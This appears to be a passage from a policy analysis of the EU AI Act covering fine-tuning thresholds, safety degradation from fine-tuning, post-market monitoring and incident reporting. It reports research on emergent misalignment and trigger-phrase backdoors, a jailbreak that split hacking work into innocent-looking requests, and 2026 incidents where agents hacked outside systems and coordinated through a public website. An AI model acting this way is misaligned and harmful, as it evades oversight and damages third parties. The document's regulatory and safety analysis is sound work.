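### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes its provider. In the European Commission's view, set out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that compute, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

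A standard estimate for training is 6 operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters once on one billion tokens therefore takes about:

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 operations

This is about 5,500 times smaller than the threshold of one third of 10^25. The software firm's 5,000 conversations, at 400 tokens each, contain 2 million tokens, so its job would be nearly three million times smaller than the threshold.

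The same estimate shows what the rule measures. Suppose the provider trains a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens, and a customer then trains all of it on another *d* tokens. The customer crosses the threshold when

6 × *N* × *d* > (6 × *N* × *D*) / 3, or *d* > *D* / 3

The number of parameters cancels out, which suits the Commission's aim of treating large and small models equally. But the result measures how much data the customer used, regardless of its content.

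The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines are more flexible, because they call the figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, also describes the figure as a general presumption. A small but dangerous modification could therefore still make a customer a provider, which would reasonably surprise a customer that relied on the FAQ. Neither the FAQ nor the guidelines bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act.

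A customer of a closed model may also be unable to apply the test, because it often knows neither the number of parameters nor the original training compute. The provider knows both. Secrecy can lower the customer's threshold. If a provider disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. If it withheld the figure and the customer could not estimate it, the threshold would be one-sixth of that. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also do not specify whether a series of small modifications should be counted together. The law firm advises customers to keep a running total.

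### Changes to the rule

According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the consultation draft of the guidelines would also have made a modifier a provider if its work pushed the combined compute past 10^25 operations. Under the draft, a customer that added 2 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines omits this route. Because the customer's addition is less than a third of the original compute, the customer would normally take on no provider duties.

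The European Commission has said that its approach may change as technology and the market evolve, but there is no clear sign that it has revised the one-third rule. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI 18 July 2026, but the year is probably an error, since the Commission's page dates its guidelines 18 July 2025.

Other guidelines, on substantial modifications of high-risk systems, were still in preparation in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. The Act has a separate test for these modifications, which compares the changed system with the one its maker originally assessed. A customer could pass one test and fail the other. If a recruitment firm retrains its screening tool to rank existing employees for promotion, it may need a new assessment of the system even though the retraining used almost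 no compute.

### What stays with the original provider

The software firm in the example takes on no provider duties for its private version, and its support assistant is not normally high-risk. The Act therefore does not require the firm to assess whether fine-tuning has made the model more dangerous, and nobody else has to unless that duty stays with the original provider.

Orrick says the guidelines do not address this point but concludes that responsibility implicitly remains with the original provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* reaches the same conclusion for modest fine-tuning of a model supplied through an interface. A customer that sells the modified model under its own name may be an exception. By analogy with the rule for high-risk systems, Hacker and Holweg would treat a company offering "PromptCompany-GPT" as the model's provider, but not if it used an invented name such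 as "UnicornGPT".

Hacker and Holweg doubt that the duty should stay with the original provider, which often does not know, and is not allowed to know, what its customers are doing. They therefore argue that some customers should count as providers even well below the one-third threshold. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, and the original provider had no part in the training, nobody would have to assess the result.

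That argument is strong for a model that people download, because its maker may never learn that someone has trained it further. It is much weaker for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider receives the data, runs the job and stores the result. Confidentiality may prevent the provider's staff from reading the examples, but it need not prevent the provider from running automatic checks or testing the fine-tuned model.

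The guidelines give another reason to leave the duty with a provider that hosts the service. The European Commission considers that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and it gives fine-tuning through an interface as an example. If the provider counts as the modifier, the one-third rule does not apply, because it concerns only other companies. The Commission treats a provider's later development of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, and the provider must assess systemic risk throughout the lifecycle.

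The provider could argue that the customer is the modifier, because the customer chose the data and the purpose and the provider trained the model on the customer's behalf. The Commission leaves this to be decided case by case. The answer makes little difference for nearly every real fine-tuning job, because either the provider is the modifier and keeps its duties, or the customer is the modifier but falls far below the threshold for becoming a provider.

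Cloud platforms complicate this because, when Amazon runs a fine-tuning job on an Anthropic model, the customer's data and the private version may stay with Amazon. Anthropic would remain the model's provider but would not be best placed to see what customers make from it. Its contract with Amazon could, for instance, require a set of safety tests for every private version. Orrick suggests including reporting duties, audit rights and limits on modifications in contracts with customers, and the same terms would make sense in the contract with Amazon.

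### How fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

Several research groups have shown that people can deliberately weaken a model's safeguards through further training. Research has also found that further training can weaken safeguards unintentionally, which is more relevant to the software firm.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them on 330 harmful requests before and after. GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface, complied with about 5% of the requests before fine-tuning and over 30% afterwards. For a small Llama 2 model, the share rose from below 1% to more than 15%. A customer who fine-tuned a model this way would have done nothing wrong, and a filter for harmful training examples would have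 found little to remove.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported a different effect. The researchers used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

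Betley and colleagues also trained control models. One was trained on secure code and showed no such change. Another was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It showed almost no misalignment either. Since the code was the same, the original model had apparently generalized from examples of an assistant harming its user without telling them. This makes training data harder to screen, because checking the code alone would not distinguish the two datasets.

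Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. A version of Betley and colleagues' study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

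Even data without bad advice can have surprising effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and another group of colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then began to answer questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. No data filter would have reason to flag the bird names as harmful. The result was harmless too, but it shows that the content of a training file can be a poor guide to what a model will learn from it.

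These experiments do not show how often real customers cause such problems. The researchers chose their data and some of their questions to reveal an effect, and a model that talks about enslaving people will not necessarily act on the idea when it has tools. The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026, so a provider should not assume the same percentages apply to newer models. Still, the software firm's conversations could contain a weak form of the same pattern if staff sometimes gave customers false reasons for refusing a refund. Nobody could tell from the amount of data whether that would matter.

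The damage may be easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour. A provider that hosts private versions could do this training itself, but it would first have to notice the problem.

### Hostile and ordinary training under the Code

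The Code mentions fine-tuning attacks in two places. Measure 5.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. Appendix 3.3 requires the provider to test whether its mitigations work, including under the same kinds of pressure. Appendix 3.2 instead treats fine-tuning as a method evaluators use to bring out a model's abilities.

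How robust the mitigations must be depends partly on the provider's release and distribution strategy. A provider that keeps its model's parameters secret and sells no fine-tuning faces less risk from malicious training, unless someone steals the model. If it offers a fine-tuning service to the public, criminals can use it too, so the provider's tests must reflect what they could achieve with the service. If the service opens after the model's release, the provider should reconsider its assessment then, because the original may have assumed that outsiders could not train the model.

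Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires the provider to consider how far its mitigations work as planned and how likely their effectiveness is to change. If ordinary training makes a model comply with six times as many harmful requests, the mitigation is no longer working as planned, whatever the customer intended. A provider might still argue that the Code ignores the software firm's fine-tuning because the firm is not attacking anything. The words "fine-tuning attacks" support that argument, but they appear only as an example of adversarial pressure, which is one of several things the provider must consider.

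The Code's definition of a model includes "versions fine-tuned for different purposes", which also supports assessing the versions that customers fine-tune. A single private version, such as a shop's chatbot, will rarely matter to a systemic risk, but twenty thousand might if the provider's training service had weakened the safeguards in a large share of them. The Model Report must also describe the versions that the provider makes available, including differences in their mitigations and systemic risks. A provider could describe customers' versions by type, but it would have to know whether the types differ in risk.

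The expected-use minimum in Appendix 3.2 is harder to apply because it depends on integrations, and fine-tuning is not itself an integration. It changes the model before anyone builds a system around it. But B's integration contains a fine-tuned model, so a provider that tests B with the standard version has not tested what the shops will use. If the provider has advertised fine-tuning for support assistants, it can hardly claim that it never considered a support assistant built on a fine-tuned model.

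Some safeguards work outside the model, so fine-tuning does not remove them. A provider that hosts every private version can run the same classifiers on all their inputs and outputs. This is an advantage over releasing the parameters for download, which lets users leave the classifiers out. But a classifier for weapons requests will not detect that a support assistant has become more willing to deceive customers. The provider has to examine the private version's behaviour to find such changes in its propensities.

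### Can a provider call a modification unforeseeable?

The European Commission justifies the one-third rule partly on the ground that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee the change in systemic risk" caused by very large modifications. This is convincing when another company downloads a model and trains it for months, but less so when the provider runs the modification on its own computers. A job of that size would need trillions of tokens, and the provider would have to reserve the computing power in advance.

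For smaller jobs, a provider that sells fine-tuning knows that customers will modify the model, because they pay to do so. It can learn a good deal about the kinds of modification from earlier customers' files, or from automatic summaries if its staff are not allowed to read them. But it cannot reliably predict how a particular file will change the model's behaviour. For example, a careful provider might have failed to predict the result of the bird experiment.

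This uncertainty is a weaker excuse for not assessing fine-tuning than for not assessing most integrations. A provider that has never heard of integration C, the framework that runs fifty copies of a model, cannot test it. With hosted fine-tuning, the provider has the finished version before the customer does, so it can measure the change instead of having to foresee it.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss two ways to assess how much a modification changes a model. An evaluator can compare the model's abilities or individual answers before and after the modification, or rely on indirect signs such as the compute and data used. Indirect signs are useful to a regulator that cannot test every model, but a provider that hosts both the original and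 the modified model needs them much less.

Hacker and Holweg would also look beyond compute, keeping the one-third threshold but adding *consequence scanning*, a structured review of what could go wrong with a modification. If the review found major risks, the customer would become a provider even if the fine-tuning job was very small. The review would catch the model trained on hate speech, but probably not the one trained on bird names, because nothing in the data would look dangerous. The proposal would also put heavy duties on small firms. A company with 5,000 support conversations is poorly equipped to do the systemic-risk assessment that Article 55 requires, while the provider already has the staff and tests for it.

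In a hypothetical example, a provider's customers create 20,000 private versions a month. At the earlier price of $2,000 for each configuration and risk, testing every version for the four mandatory risks would cost $160 million a month. A short test of 1,000 prompts, at one cent each, would cost $10 per version, or $200,000 a month for all of them. If the standard model complied with 10 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and a private version complied with 60, the difference would be far too large to be due to chance, and the provider could hold that version back for a fuller test. If the short test wrongly flagged one harmless version in a thousand, staff would still have about 20 false alarms a month to review.

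The provider could make the full tests more useful by running them on a few typical kinds of fine-tuning before it opens the service. These would be reference integrations with training data as one of the settings. CERRE explains that, under the rules for high-risk systems, an update is unlikely to count as a substantial modification if the maker's declared plan for future changes already covers it. A model provider could likewise publish the kinds and amounts of training data that it has tested. Fine-tuning jobs within those limits would need only the short test, while others would wait for a longer test.

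A short test would still miss some problems. Betley and colleagues trained one version of their model to behave badly only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, and it otherwise seemed normal. A customer may also connect its private version to tools that the test did not include. The support assistant might refuse all 1,000 harmful prompts and still have learned from old conversations to approve any refund when someone threatens to complain.

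## Monitoring integrations after release

Even a careful provider will miss some integrations before release, because nobody has built them yet. For these, the Code relies on *post-market monitoring*, gathering information about a model from its release until the provider stops offering it. Monitoring may be the only way a provider can learn about integration C, the outsider's framework that runs fifty copies of a model together. The value of monitoring depends on how much the provider can see and how much harm happens before anyone notices.

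### What a provider must watch

Measure 3.5, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires "appropriate" monitoring, which should help the provider judge whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The provider must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects. Because of the "and/or", a provider can concentrate on effects, such as reported break-ins, and pay less attention to the tools that customers have connected.

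The Measure specifically requires a provider to monitor its model only in systems that the provider itself offers or uses, which include integration A, its own coding agent. For B, the support assistant, and for C, the provider only has to "take into account" a list of eleven example methods. Several of these could help the provider find C, including searches of software repositories and public forums, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and channels through which users can report problems.

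The provider must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, that version's written reasoning if available, and a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. An outside evaluator could therefore connect the model to C and publish the results before the provider's staff knew about the integration.

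As the Code defines it, monitoring ends when the provider stops making the model available. That works for a hosted model, because nobody can use it after the provider switches it off. But downloaded copies still work, and people can keep building new integrations around them for years.

### From discovery to a new assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Examples include additional tools, more computation at inference time, and material changes in how people use the model or integrate it into systems. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can also be a ground, so an incident involving another provider's model may require a provider to reassess its own.

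An update takes more than editing a document. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment whenever these conditions arise, although the provider can reuse any earlier work that still holds. In an invented timeline, C appears on day 0, some weeks after the model's release:

1. On day 20, an employee searching code repositories finds C. The provider had assumed that no customer would run more than ten cooperating copies, and had listed that assumption among the conditions for accepting the risk.
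2. By day 27, quick automated tests show that fifty copies can complete hacking tasks that one copy cannot.
3. By day 55, the provider has finished a full assessment lasting 20 business days.
4. On day 62, managers approve the updated Model Report.
5. By day 69, the AI Office has access to it, because the provider must supply an update within five business days of approval.

The tests in step 3 must cover large groups of agents. The expected-use minimum does not mention integrations already in use with the model itself, but a provider could hardly exploit this, because its staff have certainly considered C by this point.

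The AI Office first sees the new report almost ten weeks after C appears. Only the last step has a fixed deadline. For the other steps, the Code allows a "reasonable amount of time". But if the provider deliberately changes the model, for example by adding its own feature for running fifty copies, it must finish the assessment before offering the change.

The provider may also have to act during those ten weeks. If it can foresee after the quick tests that the risk will soon be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to respond, perhaps by limiting how many sessions a customer can run at once.

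Providers must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe for every identified risk. The first exception does not mention integrations, so a provider could argue that C changed how people integrate the model without changing its affordances, and skip the scheduled update. C would still require an unscheduled update, but only if the provider had noticed it, and scheduled reviews are most useful for finding changes that nobody has noticed. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise agents.

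### What a provider can see

Monitoring by the provider itself depends heavily on how customers get the model. The table describes typical arrangements, which individual contracts may change.

| Channel | What the provider can see | Privacy and confidentiality limits |
|---|---|---|
| Its own product | Conversations, tools, approvals and often the outcome | Data protection law restricts use to legitimate, stated purposes; business customers may exclude their content from analysis |
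| Its direct interface | Inputs, outputs, tool descriptions and volume, but not what the customer's software does next | The contract limits how the provider may use customers' data; logs usually expire |
| A cloud reseller | Sales figures and perhaps total usage | The reseller normally keeps prompts and answers from the provider |
| A customer with no data retention | The request while the model is processing it, and afterwards any counts or warnings that the contract allows | Staff cannot go back and read the text |
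| Downloadable weights | Nothing from the running model; only public code, forum posts and incident reports | Users' data never reaches the provider; data protection law still covers personal details in public posts |

If someone runs C from a single account on the direct interface, the provider can see fifty simultaneous sessions whose inputs contain one another's messages. A counter that records only the number of sessions and the similarity of their instructions would be enough to detect this pattern without reading the messages. The provider could also use the counter for a customer with no data retention if the contract permitted it. Someone who spread C over fifty accounts would be harder to detect.

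If C used the model through a cloud reseller, only the reseller could see the same pattern. Amazon, for instance, tells customers of its Bedrock platform that model providers cannot see their prompts or the answers. The provider could ask the reseller to run the counter and pass on warnings without sharing any of that text. If C ran downloaded weights, there would be no reseller to ask, so the provider would depend on C's public web page and on reports of harm.

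For B, confidentiality matters as much as privacy. The assistant's inputs contain shoppers' names and addresses, which data protection law covers, and the shop's prices and the software firm's instructions to the model, which are trade secrets. When a provider processes such data on a customer's behalf, EU law generally lets it do so only on the customer's instructions, so the contract has to settle in advance whether safety analysis is allowed. These contracts are more important because the Code's drafters dropped a plan to make licensees report evidence of risk.

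Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, as well as tools for complaints and whistleblowers. The software firm behind B could use the channel to tell the Office about a dangerous weakness even if the model provider had no permission to look at the firm's data.

### Studies of ordinary use

Providers can study large numbers of conversations without having staff read them. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise each conversation without personal details. It then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small, and shows analysts a description of each remaining group and its size. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation had broken the rules, but the accounts' prompts had the same structure.

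A pattern like that would reveal C, but the privacy protection could hide it. If the system drops every group with fewer than 100 customers and only 40 use C, analysts will never see it. A provider could lower this minimum for combinations of tools, because the tools people use identify them less easily than the subjects they discuss.

The February 2026 Anthropic study that found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls also tracked how people supervise agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%.

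A test before release could not have measured either trend, because both depend on users' habits. The trends still matter for test design, because a test in which a person approves every action would resemble fewer sessions as customers gained experience.

Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls on the public interface had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these classifications from the text available to it, so it may have missed approvals that took place in customers' own software. A rate of 0.8% amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions per million tool calls. Most of those will be harmless emails, and the figure does not show how many could contribute to a systemic risk.

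### Misuse that providers found

Providers also publish threat reports about people they catch misusing their models. Most of these cases reveal little about new integrations. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mainly using AI to speed up methods they already had.

Anthropic's reports from the same year contain clearer examples of integrations that changed the risk. In August 2025, the company described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal reached that many victims even though Claude Code was Anthropic's own product, where the company could best see how its model was being used.

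In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security tools. It tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each operation. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, such as reporting login details that didn't work.

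The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking requests and claiming to be a legitimate security firm. A test of Claude's hacking skill could have shown that it was able to do much of the work, but not that its safeguards would fail when a framework hid the operation's purpose. The campaign is therefore a reason to test safeguards inside a scaffold that splits up tasks. A provider could have built such a test without knowing about this group or its software.

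In both cases, the provider ran the product itself. If the group had used a model with downloadable weights, no provider would have had logs to examine, and the victims or their security firms would have had to discover the campaign. Threat reports therefore undercount misuse in the channels that providers can monitor least.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Commitment 9 of the Code sets specific deadlines for these reports, which run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose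 AI by July 2025.

| Type of incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting duty covers indirect involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger it. If someone used C to break into a hospital's network, the provider would have five days to submit an initial report after learning that its model was involved. It would then update the report at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and submit a final version within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include the chain of events, the model outputs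 that contributed and any related pattern found through monitoring.

A provider can supply those details only if it recorded them before it knew they would matter. One of the Code's recitals warns that information about an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time the provider learns of it. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. But a provider can't complete the template from logs that have expired, and logs may never have existed for a customer with no data retention.

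Several incidents in 2026 tested these rules. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes one at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, which disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came during an internal test at the company, from agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office.

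OpenAI did not file a report on two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

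The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, not in a customer's product, so it is weak evidence about what providers miss in downstream systems. But a company should be able to monitor its own tests more closely than anything its customers build. The message board is also directly relevant to C. A provider that tests a group of agents with no shared memory might assume that they cannot coordinate, but they may be able to do so through any website where they can post.

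It is harder to say whether the unreported incidents were serious enough. Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about the threshold, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading it narrowly. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Unlike the Code, it does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, and the Code gives priority to the Act's definitions. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in that damaged nothing does not count. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

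The AI Office has started to use its powers in this area. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the Office's formal requests covered "monitoring how models are used", among other subjects. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release. That objection would not apply if a released model caused harm in a customer's system.

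If monitoring reveals a serious danger, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model or order its recall, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier stressed in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider can comply within hours if it hosts the model, but no one can retrieve weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### When monitoring can replace a test

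Monitoring cannot replace the tests that Appendix 3.2 requires. Providers can therefore choose between testing and monitoring only for integrations that neither of the appendix's minimums covers, such as a design that seems possible but that nobody is known to have built.

For these, a rough calculation helps. Let *p* be the probability that the integration causes harm, *H* the size of the harm if nobody intervened, *s* the share of it that occurs before the provider detects and stops it, and *u* the part of that share that nobody can undo. The expected loss with monitoring alone is:

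*p* × *H* × *s* × *u*

The provider has to monitor the model in any case, so the cost of monitoring does not affect the comparison. A test that would reliably reveal the problem and let the provider fix it is worth running if it costs less than this expected loss.

Suppose that testing a large group of agents costs $200,000 and that, in each of three cases, *p* is 10% and *H* is $20 million. The cases differ only in how quickly the harm occurs and how much of it people can reverse.

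| Harm | Share before detection (*s*) | Part that nobody can undo (*u*) | Expected loss with monitoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds | 20% | 25% | $100,000 |
| Slow theft of customer records | 20% | 100% | $400,000 |
| Fast theft of customer records | 90% | 100% | $1.8 million |

Monitoring is the cheaper choice for the refunds, because shops can recover most of the money. It is inadequate for the records, even if the provider detects both problems equally fast, because nobody can undo a data theft. The case for testing is stronger when harm happens quickly. The Code's appendix on the nature of systemic risks lists both factors, as high velocity and harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse".

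The distribution channel can also affect whether the test is justified. If the refund assistants ran on downloaded weights, the provider could neither detect the problem nor stop it, so *s* would be close to 100%. The expected loss would rise to $500,000, which would justify the test even though the harm is largely reversible.

Tests are also imperfect. If the test had only a 40% chance of revealing the slow theft, it would save an expected $160,000, less than it cost. The provider might do better to spend the money on faster detection, since halving the share of the theft that occurs before detection would save $200,000.

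The calculation is least reliable for the risks that the Code treats as most serious. A provider may be unable to tell whether the probability of a catastrophic attack is one in a thousand or one in a million. If the attack would cause $50 billion in harm, with 90% of it occurring before detection and none of it reversible, the expected loss is $45 million at the higher probability and $45,000 at the lower. Only the higher estimate justifies the $200,000 test. Monitoring cannot show in time which estimate is right, because a long period without an attack is weak evidence about such a rare event, and the attack itself might be the first clear evidence.

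A provider can sometimes expand access gradually, based on monitoring, instead of choosing between a full test and a full release. Measure 5.1 gives this as an example of a safety mitigation. The provider could let 2% of its customers run large groups of agents for a month while it watched for problems. If harm grew in proportion to the number of customers, the expected loss from slow theft during the trial would fall from $400,000 to $8,000. Such a trial works for accidents and common weaknesses, which a small sample of customers is likely to encounter, but much less well against a deliberate attack, because one customer with fifty copies may be enough to carry one out.
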